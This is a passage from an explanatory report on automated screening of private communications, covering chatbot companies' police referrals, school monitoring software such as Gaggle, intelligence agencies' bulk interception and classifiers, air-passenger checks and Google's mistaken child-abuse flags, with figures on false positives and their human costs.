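Reporting these messages was understandable, since the reviewers could not know whether she had a gun or meant what she wrote, but that does not settle whether she committed a crime. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry*, the law covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them. A diary in a drawer would presumably not qualify. If a chat with Claude does, it may be only because Anthropic's staff can read it, in which case the monitoring would have helped to turn a private note into an offence.

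In two other cases, users had threatened Anthropic. Brinsa, relaying the San Francisco Standard, describes a man who told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic reported him to the police the following Tuesday, and has said its safeguards worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. In the other case, a man in South Korea threatened on 24 November to blow up the company's headquarters. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that police went to his home on 2 December, with a special operations unit on standby, found no explosives and concluded there was no concrete risk. He told them he had sworn at the chatbot as a joke because its answers annoyed him.

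The Korean referral looks like a false positive if screening is meant to find people who would really have attacked. If it is meant to find criminal threats, the referral may still prove correct, because the authorities were considering whether the man had committed an offence. A company could also argue that its reviewers were right to pass on a threat they could not check. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to choose one of these definitions before publishing a meaningful error rate. A company that is also the supposed victim has a further problem, because its staff have to judge a threat against themselves.

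These cases do not show how typical such referrals are. Reporters learn of referrals mainly through arrests, court files or police operations, and OpenAI chose the Brazilian example itself. Referrals that the police dismissed after a phone call are probably missing.

### Reporting sooner or leaving people alone

Supporters of earlier reporting can argue that a ban achieves little. It removes one account, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter used another. It also doesn't warn the person threatened or get the user help. Solomon said after meeting OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The police can find out things a reviewer can't learn from a chat, such as whether the user owns a gun or whether a former partner has complained. Police inquiries are therefore a more independent check than a second reading of the same text. A quick inquiry might clear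 an innocent user or, as in Palm Beach County, uncover threats that the victim had not reported.

Geist argues the opposite in the opinion article *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He warns that low reporting standards could expose users to police investigations, and that a duty to report would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, because technology companies handle almost everything people write. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots, including messages from people in poor mental health. OpenAI has said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

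Critics also fear that reporting will deter people from seeking help. The article in 虎嗅网 compares the problem to the Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court held in the 1970s that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten. If users expect to be reported, those with violent thoughts may hide them, and the chatbot then cannot calm them down or suggest treatment. A therapist also knows the patient and can ask another question before calling anyone, whereas a company's reviewer reads a stranger's words. Studies of self-censorship would be needed to estimate how many people would hold back. Because this effect could lead to deaths, reporting may reduce safety as well as privacy.

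Unlike a diary or a therapist, a chatbot can help a user plan an attack. That gives a chatbot company a stronger reason to monitor chats than an email provider has to read emails between friends. It is a good reason to refuse help and investigate further, but it does not determine how likely an attack must be before the company should call the police.

The evidence for referral is strongest when a user repeatedly returns to a plan against an identifiable person, as in Palm Beach County, and much weaker for a single outburst. Geist wants companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and their yearly totals of disclosures to the police. Geist would let governments set uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates for referrals.

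The right threshold also depends on what the police do next, which the company does not control. Officers visited the man in South Korea and left once they found no danger, while the farmer in Brazil spent 54 days in detention. Both reports went through the FBI to another country's authorities. A company that applies the same threshold everywhere therefore exposes its users to very different harms if it is wrong.

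## Monitoring software in schools

Outsiders can sometimes check what happened after monitoring software flagged a pupil in an American public school, because public-records laws require districts to release many of their files on request. Reporters have used these laws to find out how many alerts a district received and how its staff judged them. Enrolment figures also make it possible to calculate the share of pupils the software flagged, which nobody can do for ChatGPT's users. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can check what happened to most of the users those companies reported.

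### What the software reads

Gaggle, one of the best-known products, covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 districts, according to a 2025 investigation that The Hechinger Report published with the Associated Press and the Seattle Times. It scans what pupils write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and what they do on their own devices while logged into a school account. The software looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide and violence.

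Competitors include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Systems. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Twelve offered to scan private communications such as emails and documents, 11 covered searches and browsing, and seven covered social media. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock wherever they were, and six monitored at least some activity on personal accounts. Securly also prompts pupils to reconsider when they type something harassing, similar to the on-device warning Levy and Robinson proposed.

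When Gaggle's software flags something, it sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. Lawrence Public Schools in Kansas described Gaggle's two alert levels in reply to a records request (Budington, *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*). "Possible Student Situations" are imminent threats, and Gaggle contacts an administrator immediately. "Questionable Content" covers anything else an administrator should know about, including cyberbullying, mentions of suicide without an imminent threat, and violent or sexual stories.

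The school usually decides whether to involve the police. If nobody at the school answers an urgent call, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil. Netsweeper is the only other company of the 14 that says it contacts the police itself.

Only six of the 14 companies mention human reviewers on their websites. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the other eight, although Gaggle says its staff review every potential concern before it reaches a school. A company's website can therefore be a poor guide to what its product does.

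### How many alerts are false

Gaggle sent the Lawrence school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to an Associated Press analysis of district records in Lurye's *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework. One pupil said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health". Several members of a photography class had to go to the principal's office because the software had flagged their pictures for nudity. It had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, so only those who had kept copies could show that it was wrong. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

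The precision of these alerts was therefore just over a third, even after Gaggle's reviewers had checked them. That is far lower than for Google's hash matching, where reviewers rejected about one match in 200. But school staff, who knew the pupil or could ask, judged which alerts were a "non-issue", while Gaggle's reviewers had only the text. A gory short story fits Gaggle's definition of questionable content, but the teacher who set the assignment can still consider it a non-issue.

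Urgent alerts may be much more accurate than alerts overall. Of the first 188 alerts in Lawrence, nine were urgent and about 95% were for questionable content, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. If later alerts had a similar mix, the two-thirds figure mostly reflects questionable-content alerts and is a poor measure of accuracy for the more serious ones. The superintendent apologised to staff for alerts that interrupted their time off without requiring urgent action.

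According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report*, the company scanned almost 6.9 billion items nationwide in the 2024–25 school year. People reviewed more than 8.7 million of them, and schools received 482,203 alerts. The software therefore flagged about one item in 790, and reviewers forwarded about one flag in 18 to schools.

If a third of those alerts were real concerns, as in Lawrence, and the reviewers never dismissed a real one, then about 2% of the software's flags were correct and its false positive rate was about 0.12%. The invented tool in the earlier example had a similar false positive rate, 0.1%, but a precision of only 0.09%. Gaggle's software has a higher precision because pupils write something worrying far more often than the one message in a million assumed in that example. The estimate is rough, since Lawrence may not be typical and one alert can cover several items.

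Other districts have released less complete figures.

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds judged non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 pupils flagged | Many serious, many false, no count |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | District does not measure effectiveness |
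| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

The Vancouver figure is about 10% of the district's pupils. At its School of Arts and Academics, Gaggle flagged the communications of about one pupil in four. One of those pupils had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. Many pupils at an arts school write fiction, which may explain the higher rate. Vancouver officials consider even a false alarm useful, and a counsellor said such an alarm gave her a chance to meet a pupil she might not otherwise have met.

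Tips from people are hard to compare with software alerts. The Colorado Attorney General's Office, in its *February Report 2026*, classed 97.7% of that school year's reports to the state's tip line, Safe2Tell, as valid and only 1.6% as false. Pupils who report a classmate know much more about the situation than a scanner does. But "valid" is an easier standard than the one Lawrence staff applied. As an example of correct use, Safe2Tell gives a tip about a pupil who regularly brought a knife to school, though the person reporting it did not think the pupil was dangerous. Many of the Lawrence non-issues might also count as valid by that standard.

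Records requests can't reveal the pupils the software missed, so they provide no figure for recall. A Vancouver counsellor said pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. An Owasso pupil stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

### Arrests and forced hospital stays

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle monitored the account, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation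 and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. As with chatbot referrals, the harm depended on how adults responded to the flag, and in this case the girl spent a night in jail instead of talking with a teacher who knew her.

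Police can also respond quickly to words that a pupil never sent. At a West Palm Beach school that was testing Lightspeed's software, two pupils typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer, then deleted it. They were taken away about five minutes later, according to a student journalist who had interviewed the teacher. Lurye also describes a Florida girl whom police arrested at school after she joked about school shootings on Snapchat, but in that case Snapchat's own software detected the comment.

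Polk County's 72 hospitalisations took place under the Baker Act, a Florida law that allows authorities to have people examined against their will if they may be a danger to themselves or others. That is about one for every seven of the 500 alerts. The ratio may be misleading, because the 500 were probably a selection of the more serious alerts. The district has more than 100,000 pupils and should have received thousands of alerts a year at Gaggle's average rate.

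It is not clear how many of the 72 to count as successes without knowing what doctors found and how the pupils fared afterwards. Some of those pupils may be alive because of an alert. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

### Does monitoring prevent suicides?

School staff have good reasons to believe that monitoring software helps pupils. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A Vancouver counsellor, who receives three or four alerts a month, said families often have no idea their child is struggling. Near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that Gaggle would pass them to a member of staff. A former superintendent there called it the pupil's way of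 asking for help.

Gaggle says it helped save 1,088 lives in 2024–25, or about one for every 25 emergency calls it made that year. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the company designed this measure itself. Even when an alert is correct and staff act on it well, they may not know whether the pupil would otherwise have died.

Surveys of users give even less reliable figures. When Lawrence forwarded the records request about evidence of effectiveness, Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing intellectual property. It pointed to a survey of educators in which 209 Gaggle customers gave a median estimate of one suicide prevented for every 200 pupils monitored over two years. At that rate, Gaggle would have prevented 30,000 suicides among its 6 million pupils in two years, but its own count is 6,344 lives saved in five years. The customers were evidently counting alerts about suicide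 as suicides prevented. Lawrence had no audit of the software's effectiveness or bias.

The main independent review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2023, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. RAND's researchers wrote in Time that nobody had studied how many at-risk pupils the programs missed, or documented whether flagged pupils received care or had violent encounters with the police. According to K-12 Dive, RAND still thought monitoring could be one useful way for schools to prevent suicide.

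More recently, O'Daffer and colleagues described what school monitoring companies offer and noted that there is little research on whether their products work. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (2025) surveyed parents who had received an alert from MMGuardian, a phone app that families buy. The researchers had no access to the app's algorithm, and nobody had independently validated its alerts. An older study, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, used data from the school product Bark to link pupils' online activity with later suicidal behaviour. Such a link can help to identify pupils at risk, but it does not show that alerting a school makes them safer.

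None of these studies compares pupils in monitored schools with similar pupils in unmonitored ones. If five in 100,000 pupils died by suicide each year and monitoring prevented a fifth of those deaths, researchers would need to follow about 7 million monitored pupils and as many unmonitored ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A study of hospital treatment for self-harm could be much smaller because such treatment is more common than suicide. Districts adopt and drop the software at different times, which would give researchers natural groups to compare.

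Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three years, about as much as employing one more counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, says more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counsellors to respond. A useful study would also compare buying the software with spending the same money on staff.

### Unequal effects

In the screenshots from Vancouver, at least six pupils may have been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or about gender dysphoria. Even if the alerts correctly identified distress, they may have exposed something the pupils wanted to keep private. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Most Durham staff had said in surveys that Gaggle was helpful, but the board voted in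 2023 to drop it.

Pupils who have only a school laptop are also easier to monitor, because they do all their private writing and searching on it, while richer classmates can switch to their own devices. O'Daffer and colleagues also warn of more false positives for Black pupils and excessive discipline of disabled pupils. Classifiers flagged African American English more often in tests, which makes the warning about false positives plausible, but those tests did not use school software. The Vancouver and Durham cases show that outing happens, but not how often. No one can measure the disparities until districts publish alerts and punishments by group.

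Vancouver's school district then accidentally gave reporters links to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, without password protection, while answering a records request. Gaggle now requires a login to open such links after 72 hours. It says they must work without one until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly, often on their phones at night.

### State rules and the Lawrence lawsuit

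State laws affect school monitoring in different ways. Tennessee's requires schools to involve the police. Ohio has a rule on notifying guardians, and Gaggle has added notification features to its portal for this purpose. In Kansas, a law protecting student journalists from censorship helped pupils at Lawrence High School persuade the district to exempt their files from Gaggle, though they allege that the exemption was never honoured.

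Nine current and former pupils sued the Lawrence district in August 2025, arguing that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and freedom from unreasonable searches. That summer the district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, to save about $35,000 a year, and had not announced the change. ManagedMethods appears to have no human reviewers, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle, but a new tool has* (2025). Unless its software is much more selective than Gaggle's, school staff will have to dismiss the false flags that Gaggle's reviewers used to remove.

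The district asked the court to dismiss part of the case because it no longer used Gaggle. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected that argument and let the constitutional claims against the district continue, The Lawrence Times reported. She dismissed the claims of pupils who had graduated, since the district no longer monitors them, and removed the school board and two administrators from the case. The district says it needs monitoring software to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act. O'Daffer and colleagues say the act requires schools to filter websites, which is less invasive than tracing flagged writing to a named pupil.

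Student journalists had also requested records about the switch, and the district took months to respond. Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and compared its conduct to "stonewalling", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). The court then ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026). The right to see a school's alerts may therefore be of little use to someone who cannot afford to sue. The trial is due to begin on 4 January 2027.

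## Interception and automated screening by intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies keep their screening records secret, unlike the Lawrence school district, which had to release records that let reporters count its false alarms. The public therefore learns about the agencies' screening mainly from oversight bodies, court opinions and leaks. The most detailed official figures come from Germany, where a parliamentary committee reports how many messages the foreign intelligence service, the BND, picks out with search terms and how many prove useful.

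### How bulk interception selects messages

In bulk interception, an agency copies traffic from cable or satellite links that it expects to carry something of interest, rather than starting with a suspect. Its computers compare the traffic with a list of search terms, keep the matches and filter out material that is obviously useless. Analysts then read some of what remains and decide whether to write a report.

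The BND uses two kinds of search term. Formal terms are identifiers such as phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. Content terms are words, such as the name of a piece of military equipment. Formal terms resemble entries on a hash list, while content terms, like the words on Europol's list, pick up anyone who uses them.

German law restricts this kind of search when the traffic may involve people in Germany. The BND may monitor at most 20% of a transmission route's capacity. It may not use identifiers that single out phones or accounts in Germany or belonging to Germans abroad. The interior ministry orders each search, and the G 10 Commission, a quasi-judicial body, must approve the search terms. A separate law covers communications between foreigners abroad, which the figures below exclude.

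Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the best-known American power, agencies choose foreign targets outside the United States and identify them by phone number or email address. US providers must hand over the targets' communications. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that agencies do not need a court order for each target. The power is broad, with about 350,000 targets in 2025, but agencies do not use it to search everyone's messages for suspicious words.

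### 37 million matches, 213 useful messages

*Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2* (2012), a report by the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, the German committee that oversees the intelligence services, gives the BND's results for 2010.

| Threat | Search terms (second half of 2010) | Matches | Judged relevant | Matches per relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International terrorism | 1,808 | 10,213,329 | 29 | 352,000 |
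| Arms proliferation | 13,304 | 27,079,533 | 180 | 150,000 |
| People smuggling | 321 | 45,655 | 4 | 11,000 |
| Total | 15,433 | 37,338,517 | 213 | 175,000 |

If "relevant" counts as correct, the search terms had a precision of 0.00057%, about 160 times lower than the hypothetical tool's in the earlier example.

The committee blames spam for the low share of relevant messages. It cites estimates that spam made up about 90% of international email, and explains that the BND's content terms could include common words and words in the news, which spammers also use. But spam at that rate would explain only part of the result, because even if nine-tenths of the matches were spam, only about one in 17,500 of the remaining 3.7 million would have been relevant.

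Emails made up nearly all the false positives in the BND's terrorism and smuggling searches. Those searches matched more than 10.2 million emails, but the report lists all 33 relevant items as phone calls, web forum posts or metadata. Of the 4,860 matches that were not emails, about one in 147 was relevant. In the search for arms proliferation, 12 of the 180 relevant messages were emails, 94 were faxes and 74 were phone calls.

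The BND's results in 2010 were also unusually poor. In 2009 its terrorism and proliferation searches together produced 6.8 million matches, of which 278 were relevant. In 2010 they produced 37.3 million, of which 209 were relevant.

Software must have discarded most of the spam, since reading 37 million private emails at a minute each would have taken more than 350 people a year. A match that a computer deletes unread does much less harm than one that an analyst opens, and the committee does not report how many analysts opened. It also does not report how many messages the BND searched, so an outsider cannot calculate the false positive rate. "Relevant" is a loose standard, since a message can be useful to an intelligence service without revealing a threat.

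### Fewer words, more addresses

The number of matches fell dramatically over the following years.

| Year | Matches | Useful results | Matches per useful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (terrorism and proliferation) | 6,841,725 | 278 relevant | 24,600 |
| 2010 | 37,338,517 | 213 relevant | 175,000 |
| 2011 | Almost 3 million | About one relevant a day | 8,000 |
| 2014 (terrorism and proliferation) | 25,192 | 65 relevant | 388 |
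| 2015 | 1,964 | 52 relevant | 38 |
| 2021 | 691 | 59 reports | 12 |
| 2022 | 543 | 22 reports | 25 |

The 2011 figures come from the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium*, and those for 2014 and 2015 from a 2017 Deutscher Bundestag report. The figures for 2021 and 2022, the most recent year, come from two separate reports by the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, both titled *Bericht über die Durchführung des Gesetzes* (2024). The last two rows count reports that the BND wrote, not relevant messages, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

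In 2015 the BND used only formal terms. Its terrorism matches fell from 10.2 million in 2010 to 1,132 in 2015, but the number of relevant ones rose from 29 to 41. At least for terrorism, the BND does not seem to have needed the millions of additional matches to find more relevant ones.

The evidence on proliferation is less clear. Relevant messages fell from 180 in 2010 to 11 in 2015, and content terms may matter more here, because an unknown trading company might first attract attention by asking for a particular missile part. But the number had already fallen to two in 2014, when the BND began the year with 11,670 search terms for this threat, so the switch to formal terms can't explain the whole decline. Encryption, changes in what the BND monitored, or changes in the threats themselves may also have contributed.

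None of these reports estimates recall, and a list of known addresses will miss an attacker whom nobody suspects.

### Useful to whom, and compared with what?

American and British reviewers with access to secret files examined whether surveillance had helped investigations. In two 2014 reports, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reached opposite conclusions about two programmes.

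The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of American phone records, which showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Analysts started with a suspicious number and could follow its contacts up to three steps away. If every number had 75 different contacts, three steps would reach about 420,000 numbers, nearly all of them belonging to people with no connection to terrorism. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

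In 2015, a narrower programme replaced the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies now kept the records until the NSA asked for them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020, after the NSA had shut the new programme down, that it had cost $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI opened an investigation based on one of those leads and took no further action on the other.

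The board's other 2014 report found Section 702 valuable. It described about 30 cases in which the surveillance was the first source to reveal an unknown terrorist or plot. Most of these cases began with close surveillance of a particular person the government already had reason to suspect. That fits the base-rate argument for targeted searches, though the comparison is imperfect because Section 702 also provides the content of messages.

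The British evidence is more favourable to bulk collection. David Anderson, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, led a review of bulk powers in 2016. His team studied about 60 cases and questioned intelligence staff. He concluded that the operational case for bulk interception was proven, and that the alternatives were often slower, riskier, more expensive or more intrusive. He reached the same conclusion about bulk collection of communications records and large personal datasets, but found that the case for bulk hacking was not yet proven.

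Anderson's findings may be consistent with the American ones. An agency can use bulk data to trace a known suspect's new phone without expecting software to pick out terrorists from the whole population. His review assessed whether the powers were useful, and its terms did not require him to decide whether they were proportionate. The agencies supplied the case studies, and a collection of successes contains little information about false leads. The US board looked for cases in which a programme had changed the outcome, which is a harder test than whether its data appeared in a successful investigation.

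The US government also says that more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702. This is good evidence that officials use the programme heavily, but it does not show how many of the 350,000 targets were worth monitoring.

### Searches that should never have happened

Section 702 surveillance also collects messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets. FBI staff can search the collected messages without a warrant, using an American's name, phone number or email address. A search can be improper even when the software works perfectly, because the employee may have no good reason to run it.

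According to the online encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*, FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. The people they looked up included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists and crime victims. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the Section 702 programme in secret, called the violations "persistent and widespread". The violations show what can happen to private messages once an agency has stored them for another purpose, although they are not false positives in the usual sense because no classifier flagged these people.

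The FBI has since tightened its rules, and Congress wrote some of them into law in 2024. The bureau's reported searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. *The Restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence described this 34% rise as slight. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number might be much higher. The reported fall is large enough that some of it is probably real, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how many searches went unrecorded.

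### Scoring phone users in Pakistan

Leaked NSA slides, which The Intercept published in 2015, give a rare view of an agency testing a classifier on phone metadata from 55 million people in Pakistan. The system, called SKYNET, looked for al-Qaeda couriers by scoring users on their travel and on habits such as swapping SIM cards or switching off their phones.

The NSA had only seven known couriers to work with. One slide reported a false alarm rate of 0.008% at a threshold that missed half the couriers. Another version of the classifier had a rate of 0.18%. In a population of 55 million, the lower rate would flag about 4,400 innocent people and the higher one about 99,000. If there were 1,000 couriers in the country, the version with the lower rate would find 500 of them, and about 10% of the people it flagged would be couriers. If there were 100 couriers, that share would be about 1%.

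A 2016 Ars Technica article argued that the system might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, told the site that the test was unsound because the NSA had drawn its training and test examples from the same seven known couriers. With so few cases, one more hit or miss would have changed the measured recall considerably, and the classifier may have learned the habits of those seven people rather than the habits of couriers in general.

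The claim about drone strikes went well beyond the slides, which did not show that anyone had chosen a target from SKYNET's scores alone, as Martin Robbins pointed out in the Guardian. A list of 4,400 people for analysts to investigate is very different from a kill list, but it could still do serious harm. The slides identified Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a high-scoring match and labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and travelled to meet militants as part of his work. His movements may have resembled a courier's for that reason, and an analyst who took them as confirmation would have repeated the software's mistake.

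### A measured review stage for airline passengers

European air-passenger screening is a useful comparison because officials counted how many flags human reviewers rejected, although it uses booking data rather than private messages. Airlines send the data to national police units, whose software compares it with police databases and with patterns that supposedly indicate crime. An officer must check each match before anyone acts on it.

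In its 2020 review, the European Commission reported that the software had flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and that officers had passed on 0.11% to the authorities for further examination. For every million passengers, the software flagged 5,900, of whom officers passed on 1,100 and dismissed 4,800. If the officers were right, the software's precision was about 19%.

The EU's Court of Justice called the number of false positives "fairly substantial" in a 2022 ruling that also limited the screening. It said that at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives, a slightly higher share than the 2019 averages imply.

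This is a much better result than the BND's keyword searches, partly because a name on a watch list is more specific than a word in an email. But the 1,100 people whom officers passed on were not all criminals. A second check can confirm that a passenger is the person in the database without showing that they have done anything wrong. The published shares do not show how many of the 1,100 the authorities later cleared, or how many wanted people the software missed.

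### Public posts by visa holders

US immigration authorities screen social media for more than terrorism. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas or other groups that the United States classes as terrorist, an effort officials called "Catch and Revoke". In June 2025 the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public, and in December it extended this requirement to H-1B visas for skilled workers.

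Most of this material is public, so the software does not intercept private messages as the BND does. The distinction weakens when the government requires visa applicants to open their private profiles, because a government classifier can then screen posts meant only for friends.

The department said in August 2025 that it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. It said about 4,000 were revoked for crimes such as assault and drunk driving, and 200 to 300 for supporting terrorism. It is not possible to tell from the total how many cases began with an AI flag, how many flags officials rejected, or how many people lost a visa because someone misread a post. Judging support for terrorism is harder than recognising a wanted person's name, because a user may quote a slogan only to condemn it. Unions representing academics and other workers sued in October 2025, arguing that the surveillance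 punishes lawful speech.

### Section 702 and its overseers in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance did not stop. The law lets agencies continue under a yearly certification from the surveillance court, which had approved one in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Providers must still hand over data in the meantime.

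In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that a delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the start of a Democratic majority, which would probably reform the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) lists two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, among the supporters of a quick renewal. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

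The main dispute is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Himes argues in a fact sheet that the programme captures information about Americans only when a foreign target talks to or about them, and that the 2024 law made more than 50 reforms. The EFF and over 25 other groups want a court to approve these searches and oppose using the defence bill to avoid a full debate. A warrant rule would limit searches of stored messages but not their collection, and it would not protect foreigners, who are the programme's targets.

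When the privacy board re-examined Section 702 in 2023, a majority of its members again found the programme valuable but recommended that searches for Americans' data require the court's approval. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member and without the quorum it needs to issue findings like those of 2014 and 2023. Congress was therefore debating the law's future without a new assessment from the full board.

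### What secrecy hides

Agencies have a good reason to keep their search terms secret, since a target who learns that an email address is on the list will stop using it. But they can publish some statistics without revealing the terms. The German committee, for example, has published the number of search terms, matches and useful results.

Secrecy also makes a low number of complaints weak evidence of a low error rate, because people affected by an error may never learn of it. After a BND keyword search ends, the agency must in principle notify those whose messages it captured, but not if it deleted the data immediately. Someone whose email was matched by mistake and immediately deleted will therefore not be told. In 2022 the G 10 Commission considered whether to notify 16 people. Four received a notice, the commission agreed to leave ten uninformed for the time being, and the BND could not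 notify the other two for practical reasons.

Even an official overseer can fail to get the information it needs. The G 10 Commission asked the German government for a list of the NSA-supplied search terms that the BND had filtered out. The government refused, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the commission had no standing to bring a case over the refusal.

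## Wrongful reports and self-censorship

Unlike most targets of a mistaken interception, people a company wrongly flags for child abuse material often find out quickly, because the company disables their accounts. Some have talked to journalists, and their interviews are the best available evidence of how a false positive affects a person. Screening can also harm people who have never been flagged, if they avoid lawful reading or conversation because they think someone is watching.

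### Two fathers and their sons' medical photos

In February 2021 two American fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, photographed their young sons' infected genitals because medical staff had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and employees who reviewed them upheld the flag. The company reported both men without telling them, and local police opened investigations. The New York Times first reported the cases in August 2022, and the EFF detailed them in a commentary the next day.

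The San Francisco father, whom the newspaper called Mark, had taken his photos for a remote consultation during the pandemic. Google's employees then went through all his pictures of family and friends. They also flagged a video of him with his son, which the police used in their investigation, according to The News International's *Google flags child's groin images taken for doctor as sexual abuse material*. The Houston father, Cassio, had sent his photos to his wife through Google's chat service, according to a case summary by the law firm Neal Davis Law. A detective asked him to come to a police station, where he showed his messages with the family's paediatrician.

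The police quickly cleared both men. Mark sent Google the San Francisco police document concluding that there was "no crime committed", but the company still refused to restore his account. He lost nearly a decade of emails, contacts and photos, as well as his phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. ACS, an Australian computing association, reported that he also lost his phone number and could no longer log in to other services that relied on the account. Cassio lost his email while he was buying a house. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* cites the Times reporter as saying that neither man ever got his account back, though one recovered some data that Google had given to the police.

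These photos could not have been on any list of known images, so a classifier almost certainly flagged them. Human review did not help because the reviewers saw only a close-up of a child's genitals, not the doctor's request for it. The detective in Houston knew about the request and settled the matter quickly. Google's mistake in February 2021 is therefore easier to excuse than its refusal to correct it after Mark supplied the police finding. Google says it now updates its approach to take account of context, but its main safeguard for new images is still human review, which both of these cases had.

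A mother in Colorado got her Google account back only after four months and a call from the Times. Pixel Envy points out that by then Google should already have deleted her data under its own rules.

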